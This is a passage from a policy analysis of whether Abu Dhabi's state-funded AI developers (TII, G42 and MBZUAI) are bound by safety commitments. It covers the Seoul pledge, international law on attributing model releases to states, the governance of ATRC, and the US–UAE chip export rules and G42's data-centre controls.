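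G42 could also have argued that its Arabic models fell outside the definition, but it published a safety framework anyway. So did Magic, a small US company that makes coding models. Magic promised to adopt a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities once its models scored above 50 percent on a public coding benchmark. Developers in this position can start from METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template built around inexpensive preliminary tests. TII can use the definition as an excuse, but that does not explain why G42 didn't do the same. TII would also lose the excuse if it went back to building very large models.

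A shortage of compliance staff is the least convincing of the usual explanations for the Technology Innovation Institute's (TII) overdue framework. G42's oversight board includes a chief responsible AI officer, a head of technology risk and a general counsel, and a research institute such as TII may have nobody in comparable jobs. That might explain a delay of a few months, but TII's framework was ten months overdue by METR's December count. TII also had money. It committed $300 million to future projects when it launched its Falcon Foundation for open-source AI, three months before the Seoul summit (Technology Innovation Institute, 2024). Its work also includes AI safety and evaluation, according to Computer Weekly.

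Openness may partly explain why some signatories have not published a safety framework. On the day TII signed the pledge, its chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, said that it was committed to making its models open-source. A developer known for publishing everything cannot rely on monitoring and filters, as the usual safety framework does, so it would have to state in advance which result would make it keep a model closed. Mistral, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI also release open weights, and none of them has published a framework. Meta and Nvidia did write frameworks after releasing open-weight models, so openness does not rule one out, but it fits the pattern of missing frameworks better than staffing does.

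With only two developers and so many differences between them, no one can say which of these causes mattered most. But both answer to Abu Dhabi to some degree, both signed on the same day, and the UAE joined the Seoul Ministerial Statement the next day, so the state's signature cannot explain why one published a framework and the other did not. TII was covered by its own promise and its government's, yet it did not produce a framework. Its parent council could have ordered one at any time, but whether anyone there considered doing so is not public.

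The two cases also do not show how either developer behaves. TII may test its models carefully without publishing its rules, and G42 might drop its rules under pressure. G42's framework will not be fully tested until one of its models reaches a threshold and someone important wants to release it.

### The forums that state-funded developers have not joined

TII and G42 are unusual among state-funded developers in having signed the pledge. Its 20 signatories as of December 2025 did not include MBZUAI, OpenEuroLLM, AI Singapore or the Swiss universities behind Apertus. Other industry arrangements include almost no state-funded developers.

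The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for safety research and sharing good practice. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Under the founders' criteria, a member must develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to their safety and contribute to the Forum's joint work. These criteria don't exclude public bodies, but the founders defined frontier models as those that exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing ones. This definition is even more demanding than the Seoul one and probably keeps state-funded developers out.

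The reporting scheme under the G7's Hiroshima Process is much easier to join. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation made up mostly of rich countries, opened it in February 2025. Developers who volunteer answer standard questions about how they apply the G7's code of conduct, including how they identify risks and secure their systems, and the OECD publishes the answers. A developer does not need a frontier model to take part, so TII or ETH Zurich could file a report. Outsiders could then check the published record, which is part of what the third test requires. But a report describes what the developer already does, and filing one would not oblige TII to hold back a model.

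The newest arrangement is a voluntary accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump at the White House on 29 September 2026. No foreign developer has signed it. The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). An external auditor would improve on G42's annual review if the auditor examined models as well as documents. But the terms suit companies with boards of directors, and a university or a ministry's institute would probably need different ones.

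### Peers and ministries

One advantage of industry arrangements is speed. G42 had a framework with thresholds less than nine months after signing the pledge, in time for the summit deadline that the ministers missed.

Developers also know which tests are practical and where they go wrong. For example, OpenAI's framework includes a provision that testers should fine-tune a model if its weights will be released, because people who misuse the model will be able to fine-tune it too. State-funded open developers need this kind of detail, and nothing in the Seoul government texts is as specific. Much of this knowledge is available without membership. The Frontier Model Forum has published a guide to the components of a safety framework, and a newcomer can compare the wording of 12 frameworks in METR's collection.

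Developers can also lower each other's standards. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that several companies measure a model's risk against what competitors have already released, and warned that these companies could weaken their standards together. State-funded developers would be tempted to use the same rule because their models mostly trail the leaders, and almost any release looks harmless if a stronger model is already available.

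Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023. In version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate, Semafor reported. The Seoul pledge permits such changes if the company explains them. A state-funded developer that copied its peers' framework in 2025 would now have to decide whether to copy this change too.

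The larger problem for a body that answers to a ministry is that its head may lack the authority to keep a pledge. The head of a private company who signs one can usually also decide to withhold a model's weights. The head of TII signed for an institute whose parent council can overrule her. If the council wants a Falcon model published in time for a national event, she can cite the pledge to argue for a delay, but she can't insist on one.

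Missing the deadline also appears to have had little effect on TII. On 21 May 2025, a year to the day after the pledge and about three months after the deadline, Amazon (2025) announced that it was working with TII to expand access to Falcon. Amazon had signed the same pledge and published its own framework. If a fellow signatory was willing to expand its business with TII after it missed the deadline, it is hard to see which peers would put pressure on it. The ministers and funders who do have influence over TII are not members of these forums.

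Closer membership would also raise a problem of trust. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members agreed to share information about threats, worrying capabilities and weaknesses in their models. American companies might hesitate to tell a foreign government's research institute how to get dangerous help from their models, and the institute might need its government's permission to share its own findings. A forum could avoid this by keeping the most sensitive material among its present members and sharing test methods more widely, but state-funded developers would then get the less useful information.

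However, Abu Dhabi can act without an invitation. G42 has already written a framework that distinguishes models whose weights may be published from those whose weights must stay protected. TII's parent council could order the institute to apply the same distinction to the next Falcon model and to let an outside reviewer check the result before uploading the model.

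## How a government's promise reaches a laboratory it pays for

When a government signs an agreement about model releases, international law determines whether a release by a laboratory it funds breaches that agreement. Domestic law and practice determine whether anyone in government can stop the release first. A treaty therefore has no effect on a laboratory until the government gives it an instruction, and a ministry's order can stop a release even if no treaty exists.

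### Binding and non-binding texts

The main statement of the international rules is the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, finished in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat most of them as customary law, which binds states without a signature. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The rules of attribution determine when conduct counts as an act of the state.

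A non-binding text creates no legal obligation for a state to breach. If TII had published a dangerous model on the UAE president's personal order the day after the country signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, the release would plainly have been an act of the state, but it would not have legally breached the statement.

Whether a text binds its signatories depends on what they intended, and the Commission is drafting guidance on how to determine this. Fife (2026), chair of its drafting committee, presented the first five conclusions in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*. A clause saying that the text is not binding is "normally sufficient" to show the signatories' intention, but may not be if other clauses contradict it. A text with such a clause can also contain a procedure for settling disputes. A text's title does not decide whether it is binding. In 2017 the International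 Court of Justice treated a memorandum of understanding between Somalia and Kenya as a binding treaty. If the text does not say whether it is binding, lawyers consider several factors together, including the circumstances of its adoption and how the signatories behaved afterwards. The Seoul Ministerial Statement is easy to classify as non-binding, because on safety the ministers only recognised roles and stated ambitions.

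Some agreements are non-binding except for a single provision. Santalova, in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*, describes two codes of conduct that came up in the International Law Commission's debates, one of them an amendment to the Djibouti Code of Conduct. Both are expressly non-binding, except for a provision on mutual assistance in one and on consultations in the other. Governments wary of an AI treaty could similarly sign a non-binding agreement with one binding duty, to test models before release. The legal status of such an agreement is unsettled. Mathias Forteau, who leads the Commission's work on the subject, had written that a binding provision turns the whole agreement into a treaty, but he has since promised to deal with the exceptions separately.

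Fife noted that non-binding agreements can have binding effects under a participant's own law. For example, the UAE could order TII to follow the Ministerial Statement, and the order would bind TII even though the statement does not bind the UAE.

### When a release is an act of the state

Once a binding promise exists, attribution starts to matter. Three of the Commission's articles bear on laboratories.

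Article 4 covers state organs, meaning any body that has this status in domestic law, whatever its function. The organ may belong to the central government or to a territorial unit such as an emirate. A state cannot avoid responsibility by denying the status to a body that in fact acts as one of its organs. An organ's official conduct counts as the state's even when it is commercial or goes beyond the organ's powers.

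Article 5 covers bodies that are not state organs but that the law empowers to exercise "elements of the governmental authority", such as a private firm that runs a prison. The state is responsible only for what they do in that capacity. Anyone may publish a language model, so it is hard to see a release as an exercise of governmental authority, and Article 5 will rarely apply.

Article 8 covers people or groups who are in fact acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The instructions or control must extend to the conduct in question, so general influence over the group is not enough.

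If any of the articles covers a state-owned company, it is usually Article 8. The Commission wrote in its commentary that international law treats a company as separate from its owner, so neither owning a company nor founding it, even by a special law, is enough to make its acts the state's. It gave the example of a state-owned oil company that had seized property. The seizure was not an act of the state, because nobody had proved that the state used its ownership to direct it. For a laboratory, the proof might be an email from a ministry or the minutes of a board meeting, which another government would seldom see.

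Funding is also weak evidence that a state is responsible for what a laboratory does. In 2007 the International Court of Justice declined to attribute the Srebrenica genocide to Serbia, although Serbia had supplied money and equipment to the Bosnian Serb forces who committed it. The evidence did not show that Serbia had instructed the forces to carry out the killings or controlled the operation. By that standard, a research grant falls far short of making a university's development of a model an act of the state.

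Governments can also specify which organizations are covered instead of relying on these general rules. For example, the US included an exclusion for state-owned corporations and grantees in its July 2026 export rule for the UAE.

### What a duty to regulate would add

In the same judgment, the court found that Serbia had broken its duty under the Genocide Convention to prevent genocide, because it had made no effort to restrain forces over which it had a great deal of influence. A state can break a duty to prevent harm without having committed the harmful act, because it is responsible for its own failure to step in.

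A duty to regulate open release would work the same way. The UAE would promise to set a rule for all developers in the country and enforce it. If G42 then published a forbidden model, nobody would need to show that the state had directed the company. The UAE would be in breach if it had failed to make the rule or failed to enforce it.

Duties of this kind are weak because they usually require effort and do not guarantee a result. The court asked whether Serbia had taken the measures within its power. A government with a sensible law and competent inspectors might therefore not be in breach if a company deceived the inspectors. Negotiators could ask for a guaranteed result instead, but few governments would promise one for private companies. The request is more reasonable when the government owns the laboratory.

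The textbook chapter *State responsibility* explains that the general rules on responsibility apply whenever a state breaks a legal obligation, even if the agreement contains no remedies. The state must end the wrongful act and make full reparation, and it cannot plead that its own law prevented it from complying. But none of this undoes the release of a model, and other countries would find it hard to put a price on the harm. A binding duty is therefore mainly useful before a release, when an official who wants to delay it can point out that going ahead would be illegal.

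### TII's chain of command

The UAE's federal government signs international agreements, but TII belongs to the emirate of Abu Dhabi. This split would be a serious problem in some federations, but it is a small one in the UAE because Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed is both president of the country and ruler of Abu Dhabi.

TII's parent is the Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC). Its founding law, issued in May 2020, is in the Government of Abu Dhabi's *The Official Gazette* (2020). ATRC is a separate legal person under the Executive Council, the emirate's cabinet, which controls it closely. The Executive Council's chairman appoints ATRC's secretary-general, who runs it from day to day, and its board members, who serve three-year terms. ATRC needs the Executive Council's approval for its strategy, budget and organisational structure. Most importantly for a safety promise, the Executive Council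 can add to ATRC's functions or remove some of them. It also receives a report on ATRC's work every three months and can request one at any time.

The Executive Council thus has several ways to turn an international promise into ATRC policy. It could make testing before release one of ATRC's functions, refuse to approve a strategy that omits it, or ask to see the test results for the next Falcon model. Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed, the president's son, has also chaired both bodies. He was the first chairman of ATRC's board. By January 2024 he was crown prince and chaired the Executive Council, according to Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi forms AI and Advanced Technology Council* (2024).

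On paper, the link between ATRC and TII is less clear, because the law does not mention TII. The law allows ATRC to set up companies and laboratories, supervise government-funded research, and carry out strategies for the intellectual property its research produces. This last power presumably covers the licence under which TII publishes a model's weights. TII describes itself on its website as part of ATRC, but it has its own board, which first met in August 2020 according to The National's *Abu Dhabi launches a centre for advanced technology research* (2020). It is also legally a company, and the patent and trademark records in IPqwery's *Technology Innovation Institute* give its name as "Technology Innovation Institute – Sole Proprietorship LLC".

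TII may be older than its parent, ATRC. The first trademark filing listed in GleanMark's *Technology Innovation Institute* dates from October 2019, seven months before the ATRC law, though another body could have filed it and transferred it later.

TII's company form affects whether its releases can be attributed to the UAE. If TII is a state organ, everything it publishes is an act of the UAE, but if it is a separate company, another government would have to prove that ATRC or someone above it had directed the release. TII describes itself as part of a government council and does research for the state, and both facts are good evidence that it is an organ. A lawyer for the UAE could still point to the company form and the separate board to argue that it is not.

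No public document shows who approves a Falcon release, and the 2020 law has no provision on publishing research. Launch announcements suggest that ATRC's leadership knows about the more prominent releases in advance and that TII may handle smaller ones alone. Faisal Al Bannai, ATRC's secretary-general since 2020, spoke for the launch of Falcon-H1 Arabic in January 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *TII's Falcon-H1 Arabic sets global standard for Arabic AI*. He spoke again for the launch of Falcon-Emirati in October, telling Gulf News that having the capability at home lets the UAE "set our own priorities". But Computer Weekly's *UAE unveils Falcon Perception in push for AI independence*, about an image model with about 600 million parameters, quotes only TII's chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, and its chief researcher.

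That is weak evidence, and announcing a model is different from approving it. An official's praise also would not make a company's release an act of the state. The Commission wrote that a state must adopt the conduct as its own, and that verbal approval is generally not enough.

In practice, a phone call from Al Bannai to Aaraj would probably be enough to stop a release. But a call wouldn't create a rule, and the next secretary-general might not make one. A written ATRC policy would last longer, and a foreign government could ask to read it.

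ATRC can also influence laboratories that it does not own. It gives grants to academic institutions under standards that the Executive Council approves, and could make testing before release a condition of these grants. In Switzerland, such a condition would have to take account of academic freedom. ATRC may also sign agreements with research institutions abroad, so it could invite a foreign institute to test Falcon models without waiting for a treaty. The Commission's draft conclusions on non-binding agreements expressly include those made by state agencies and territorial units, so such an agreement would not be unusual.

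### Three releases under one promise

Suppose the UAE agreed by treaty not to let anyone in the country publish the weights of a model above a set risk level, and such a model then appeared on Hugging Face. Who published it would affect both the UAE's legal position and the chances of stopping the release in time.

The UAE would almost certainly be responsible for TII's release of the model. If TII is an organ of the state, the state itself published the model. If TII is only a company, the UAE still failed to stop a laboratory it could have stopped with one instruction, and could hardly claim to have made a reasonable effort. Aaraj, TII's board, Al Bannai, ATRC's board or the Executive Council could have withheld the model.

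MBZUAI is a harder case because a public university can be legally independent of the government that founded it. Whether it counts as a state organ would depend on its status under Abu Dhabi law. Article 5 might apply when a university awards official degrees, but not when it uploads a model, so the release itself may not be an act of the UAE. The UAE would still be answerable under its promise not to "let" anyone publish, unless it had taken serious steps to prevent the release. The government could have acted through the university's president or trustees, who could have stopped the release, or through the budget. An order from outside the university would be more awkward than one to TII, because MBZUAI competes for researchers who expect to publish their work.

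G42 is a company with private and foreign shareholders, so its release would not normally be an act of the state. But its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser, and if he approved the release, another government might argue that the state had directed it. Under the Commission's commentary, the answer would depend on whether he appeared to act as an official or as a company chairman, and outsiders may be unable to tell which because he holds both jobs. G42's governance board should have restricted the model under the company's safety framework, and Microsoft, which gained a seat on the company's board of directors with its 2024 investment, could have objected. The government could have intervened as a shareholder, but to meet its duty reliably it would need a rule that applies to companies.

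The wording of the promise therefore matters more than the details of attribution. The table compares the example treaty with a narrower one in which the UAE promises only that the state itself will not publish such models.

| Who published the model | "The state will not publish" | "The state will not let anyone publish" |
|---|---|---|
| TII | probably a breach | breach |
| MBZUAI | unclear, depends on its legal status | breach, unless the UAE made a serious effort to prevent it |
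| G42 | no breach without proof that the state directed the release | breach, unless the UAE made a serious effort to prevent it |

The narrower promise would also give a government a reason to move its best models to a company that it owns but does not visibly direct. A project can easily fall outside that promise without any intention to evade a treaty, as shown by Jais 3, which MBZUAI developed with a company.

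### The state as owner and regulator

In all three cases, someone has to decide that the model is above the risk level. One objection to the government channel is that a state that owns the developer would be judging its own model. At TII, the decision could fall to officials who paid for the model and expect to announce it. They would have strong reason to accept a favourable test result, and TII would have little reason to dispute it. Other governments could not contradict them in time without the weights.

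Defenders of the channel can reply that ownership gives one accountable decision-maker. A government that regulates a private company can say that it lacked the power to intervene or that the company misled it. Abu Dhabi could not credibly say either about TII. Its leaders also have a body that could settle the matter for all three developers. In January 2024 the emirate founded an Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, which is responsible for policies on AI research, infrastructure and investment, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *In his capacity as Ruler of Abu Dhabi, UAE President issues law*. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs it and Sheikh Khaled is his deputy. The first members, listed in Zawya's *New council to develop and implement AI policies in Abu Dhabi*, included Al Bannai, G42's chief executive Peng Xiao, and Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who has chaired MBZUAI's board of trustees.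 If these people agreed that no laboratory in Abu Dhabi would publish a model before a certain test, the laboratories would be very unlikely to defy them.

The membership of that council also supports the objection, since the people who would set the rule run or oversee the developers that would have to follow it. The reply is convincing about Abu Dhabi's ability to stop a release but much weaker on accountability, because the officials answer only to their superiors. ATRC reports to the Executive Council, and its founding law does not require it to tell the public or a foreign partner anything about its models. The law requires outside auditors, but their role is to check the accounts.

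Nuclear power offers a precedent for dividing the roles. The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires its members to keep the regulator effectively separate from bodies that promote or use nuclear energy. The UAE is a member, and in 2009 it set up a federal nuclear regulator apart from the state-owned company that was to build its reactors. A similar split for AI would leave ATRC with the power to stop a Falcon release but have someone else measure the risk. A federal AI regulator would be better than having ATRC judge TII's models, but the regulator and ATRC would answer to the same president. An institute abroad would be independent of him, but it would need the model's weights before the release.

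## What the US–UAE partnership controls

The US probably has more influence over AI in Abu Dhabi than any other foreign government. American companies design the best chips for training large models, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, must approve shipments to the UAE. The partnership that the two countries announced in May 2025 therefore includes a benefit that the US can withhold, which the Seoul texts did not. So far the US has used the partnership to control who can access the chips, and has said nothing publicly about the models that Emirati developers train on them.

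### The framework of May 2025

The two governments announced the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. The official text, the US Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, is four short paragraphs. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) published the same wording.

The US promised to support the launch of a 1 GW AI data centre in Abu Dhabi, part of a planned 5 GW campus. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The work has to meet "robust US security standards". The UAE would invest in digital infrastructure in the US, and the two governments would make investing easier for Emirati funds. They agreed to set up a working group within 30 days to carry out the plan and assess its progress.

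The governments mentioned "a set of joint commitments" without listing them, and neither appears to have published a fuller agreement. The deal's best-known figure comes from press reports, which say the UAE is allowed to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, according to Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement*. Hdeel Abdelhady, an export-control lawyer in Washington, said in EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) that outsiders do not know everything the agreements cover or how they are linked. They could therefore include an unpublished promise about AI models, though neither government has said anything that suggests one.

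### From the framework to the first chips

G42 had bought Nvidia chips under licences from the Biden administration, but the Trump administration at first excluded it from chip exports. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the US approved exports to the UAE only for American companies such as Oracle. G42 replied that its data centres already met the security conditions.

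On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 processors each. The GB300 was then Nvidia's most advanced product, according to Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025). For G42 this was about a third of its reported share for one year. According to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the approvals depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS is to monitor compliance continuously. The department did not publish the requirements. Hawkins's *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain* reports that people familiar with the approvals also declined to describe them.

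On 15 January 2026 the UAE joined Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that aims to secure the AI supply chain, from critical minerals to data centres. Its other members at that point were Australia, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UK, according to Middle East AI News' *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica*. Singapore and South Korea also fund open models, so the group now includes three state sponsors of such models, but it deals with materials and hardware.

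The partnership's working group first met on 26 March 2026, ten months after the announcement and during the US war with Iran. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, chaired the meeting with the UAE's investment minister, Mohamed Alsuwaidi. The US called its commitments, including continued access to chips for recipients that can demonstrate their security, "ironclad". The agenda covered export controls, investment screening and technology protection.

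Emirati officials said they wanted closer alignment with US technology and standards "while preserving the UAE's sovereign decision-making", according to The National's *US-UAE AI working group's first meeting 'deepens alignment'*. That reservation matters to anyone who hopes to add terms about models, because Abu Dhabi is likely to treat publishing a national model as a sovereign decision.

### The UAE rule of July 2026

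BIS changed the UAE's position in US export law with a rule that took effect on 10 July 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. BIS cited the two countries' military and commercial ties, the UAE's own export controls, and the UAE's help during Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran.

**The country group.** US export law places countries in one or more groups. BIS moved the UAE out of two groups that flag concerns about chemical and biological weapons (D:3) and missile technology (D:4), and into A:5, a group of close partners. An exception called Strategic Trade Authorization lets exporters send many sensitive goods, including some military items, to A:5 countries without applying for a licence each time. For the UAE, BIS limited this exception to recipients on an approved list.

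Exporters formally need a licence to send the most powerful AI chips anywhere in the world, but BIS enforces this only for certain groups of countries, including D:4, and for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China. Taking the UAE out of D:4 would therefore have let any Emirati buyer import these chips freely. BIS prevented this by stating that it would keep enforcing the requirement for the UAE, and it named the country in the separate rule for somewhat weaker chips. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) states that the rule changing the UAE's status does not generally ease exports of advanced computing items to the country.

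An exporter does not need a licence if the final recipient and every end user are on the approved list and have approval for chips. The list has three parts.

| Recipient | Chips without a licence | Strategic Trade Authorization |
|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | yes | yes |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | yes, until 6 April 2027 | no |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | yes | yes |

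BIS added that the approval of government agencies does not cover state-owned corporations or the agencies' contractors and grantees. It also promised to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor, but did not add it to the list. Listed recipients must still follow other rules on forbidden users and uses, such as rules against diverting goods to weapons programmes.

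The list removes many of BIS's routine opportunities to set conditions for G42. BIS can attach terms when it grants an exporter a licence, as it did in November 2025. G42's entry on the list has an expiry date but no security terms of its own. The earlier terms presumably still cover the chips G42 bought under them. G42's main reason to keep to the same standard for later purchases is that it will need BIS again in April 2027.

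### Where the rule leaves TII and MBZUAI

BIS named neither TII nor MBZUAI. Only an agency has approval automatically, and BIS could instead treat TII, a company inside a government council, as a state-owned corporation or a contractor. BIS did not define "agency" in the rule or say whether it includes bodies that belong to a single emirate. TII's parent council looks more like an agency, but every end user needs approval, so the council could not buy chips for TII unless TII was approved too.

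This gives TII a reason to tell BIS that it is an organ of the state. The UAE might regret that claim, because it would make it much harder to argue that a dangerous Falcon release was only a company's act.

MBZUAI probably has a weaker case. A university that receives government money looks like a grantee, even if the government founded it and guides its work.

TII and MBZUAI can still use advanced chips without being on the list, because suppliers can apply for ordinary licences. Either developer can also ask BIS to add it to the list. The secretary of commerce then has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. For companies seeking the wider trade exception, BIS said it would consider US security and foreign policy interests and the applicant's record of compliance. It did not mention the applicant's record on AI safety, though "security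 interests" is broad enough to include it.

A developer could also rent computing time from a listed company. BIS did not specify in the rule whether a customer who logs in remotely counts as an end user. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying the Stack* (2026) argues that US enforcement increasingly treats remote use like a physical export, and a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would write that into law. Finally, a developer can train its model abroad. The rule covers chips sent to the UAE or moved within it, and G42 has a large cluster in Buffalo, New York.

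These alternatives limit what Washington could demand from either developer. TII's 2026 models are small enough to need few advanced chips. MBZUAI trains much larger models and has more to lose from a refusal.

### G42's Regulated Technology Environment

G42 implements the security requirements through its Regulated Technology Environment, a set of rules and technical controls for data centres that hold regulated US chips. G42 developed it under guidance from both governments. It follows principles from NIST SP 800-53, the US standards agency's catalogue of security controls for information systems. Middle East AI News lists the main elements: G42 screens staff, limits physical and remote access, keeps logs, monitors the systems continuously and separates regulated equipment from the rest.

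Semafor gave more detail in October 2025. The computing halls are physically separate from systems such as security cameras and cooling, so that an intruder cannot reach the servers through them. G42 bought hardware only from Western countries, vets customers and visitors, and does not let Chinese nationals work at the sites. Sensors record activity throughout the building. An unusual rise in computing use could alert G42 that a customer was training a model large enough to raise national security concerns.

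That alert is the closest the environment comes to monitoring AI development. G42 could learn from it that a customer was training a very large model, but not whether the model could help make a weapon or whether the customer meant to publish it.

The two governments have said less about who checks these controls. The UAE's ambassador in Washington promised "regular audits, third-party validations, and active oversight by both nations' governments" in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025), but did not name the auditors. No audit of the environment appears to be public. When G42 received its chip approval, it said the environment had been approved under Commerce Department and BIS guidelines, according to AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*. Microsoft has its own right to audit how G42 uses Microsoft's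 technology, which it obtained with its 2024 investment, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

In February 2026 G42 announced that it would add a monitoring system that reports to outsiders continuously between audits. This "common operating picture" is meant to show where each regulated chip is, who controls it and whether its use is authorised. G42 also plans to use cryptography to track how much computing its clusters do. Helberg told a congressional hearing that the system would let American policymakers confirm that nobody was using G42's clusters in the UAE in breach of export rules. He said it could be "unprecedented", according to Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*. The system was still some way from finished in March, when officials at the working group's meeting described G42 and its US partners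 as "exploring" it.

If G42 builds what it has described, few industrial sites will report to a foreign government in as much detail. By comparison, the company's own safety framework calls for outsiders to review a document once a year.

### Safety testing and the release of weights

The governments did not mention safety testing of models or the release of weights in the May 2025 announcement, and neither did BIS in the July 2026 rule. The closest phrase, "responsibly deploy AI infrastructure" in the announcement, concerns data centres. G42 could therefore train a model with dangerous abilities on American chips, publish the weights and still comply with every public term.

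At least one open-weight model seems to have come out of the Regulated Technology Environment. Alvarez & Marsal credit the environment with Jais 2, an Arabic model that MBZUAI, G42's subsidiary Inception and the American chipmaker Cerebras released in December 2025. The consultants are not neutral, since they disclose that members of their team helped design the environment at a previous firm. They may also credit the environment with too much, since their other example, the medical model Med42, dates from October 2023, two years before the approval of the GB300 chips. But they present Jais 2 as a success of the system and report no objection from the US government to its publication.

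The unpublished licence terms could include conditions on models. Alvarez & Marsal, which advises King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia on its own chip licence, writes that the licence required "AI model controls" along with checks on users and data. The firm does not explain those controls, which may only keep foreign users away from certain models, but the example shows that BIS can attach conditions about models to a chip licence. If G42's licence has similar conditions, the publication of Jais 2 suggests that they do not forbid open release in general.

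Publishing weights is also hard to reconcile with the purpose of the chip controls. The Regulated Technology Environment should stop a Chinese company from training a model on G42's processors, but the company could still download a model that an Emirati laboratory trained on them and then published. Alvarez & Marsal touch on this when they complain that foreign open models trained on American chips compete with US providers. They propose more visibility into who uses the chips but no limit on publication.

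American industry is not pressing for one either. Nvidia, which supplies the chips, started the Open Secure AI Alliance, which G42 has joined. On 28 July 2026, less than three weeks after the rule took effect, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia* (Combs, 2026) quoted G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, as saying that "frontier open models are essential".

The partnership is much stronger than the Seoul Ministerial Statement on verification and penalties. Outsiders inspect G42's data centres, and G42 could lose its chips if it breaks the terms. But those terms protect hardware, bind mainly G42, and include no instructions for TII or MBZUAI on what to test before publishing.

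### Who will own G42

G42 and Core42 will lose their licence-free access on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless BIS acts. In its explanation of the rule, BIS wrote that the two will have to apply for renewed approval if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by then. Under the binding note on the list, which is stricter, the approval expires on that date "absent subsequent notice by BIS". The note does not mention becoming a U.S. company, so on its wording, doing so would not preserve the approval unless BIS also issued a notice.

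BIS did not define what counts as a US company. EnterpriseAM found that export-control specialists had never seen such a condition and did not know whether to take it seriously. To qualify, G42 might only have to incorporate in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority of its shares. It could also put its most sensitive business under a separate American board.

G42 appears to be considering a sale of shares. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that it was thinking of selling some to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين*. By September Bloomberg's sources were saying that executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, and that a new US-based entity was another option. TNW, which repeated Bloomberg's story, had not independently confirmed the talks, and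 G42 declined to discuss them. In early November G42 told EnterpriseAM only that it already had American shareholders and US-based entities and would comply with all requirements.

A sale would also hurt Abu Dhabi by weakening G42's appeal to foreign governments. G42 offers them "sovereign" computing, meaning that their data and systems stay outside other countries' legal reach. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise" this offer, because US authorities with a warrant can demand data from American companies wherever they store it.

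The condition may be a bargaining position. EnterpriseAM reported three explanations from specialists: Washington wants a way out if American technology leaks to China, something to trade in wider economic talks, or a stake in G42. The UAE also has leverage, including its investments in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI and its pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the US. Microsoft and the American investor Silver Lake, both G42 shareholders, also want the company to keep its chips.

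The outcome could change which government is able to seek safety commitments from G42. An American G42 would answer mainly to Washington, including on any future US rules for AI developers, while TII and MBZUAI would still answer to Abu Dhabi. If G42 stays Emirati, BIS will have to decide on its renewal by April, which would be a natural time to raise new terms.

### Critics and defenders

The harshest criticism comes from *American National Security for Sale*, by the Democratic minority staff of the US Senate Banking Committee. It describes how, four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, paid half a billion dollars for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. It then lists ten US policy actions that helped the UAE, including the preliminary chip agreement of May 2025 and the approval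 for G42 that November. It argues that the purchase and these actions together raise the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme.

The sequence does not prove that the UAE got the chips because of the investment. TNW noted that nobody has made a finding of improper conduct. At the February hearing, Helberg rejected the suggestion that the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had, saying the US wants to export AI chips anyway. Some of the ten actions, such as an arms sale, have other plausible explanations. The list ends in February 2026, so it omits the July rule.

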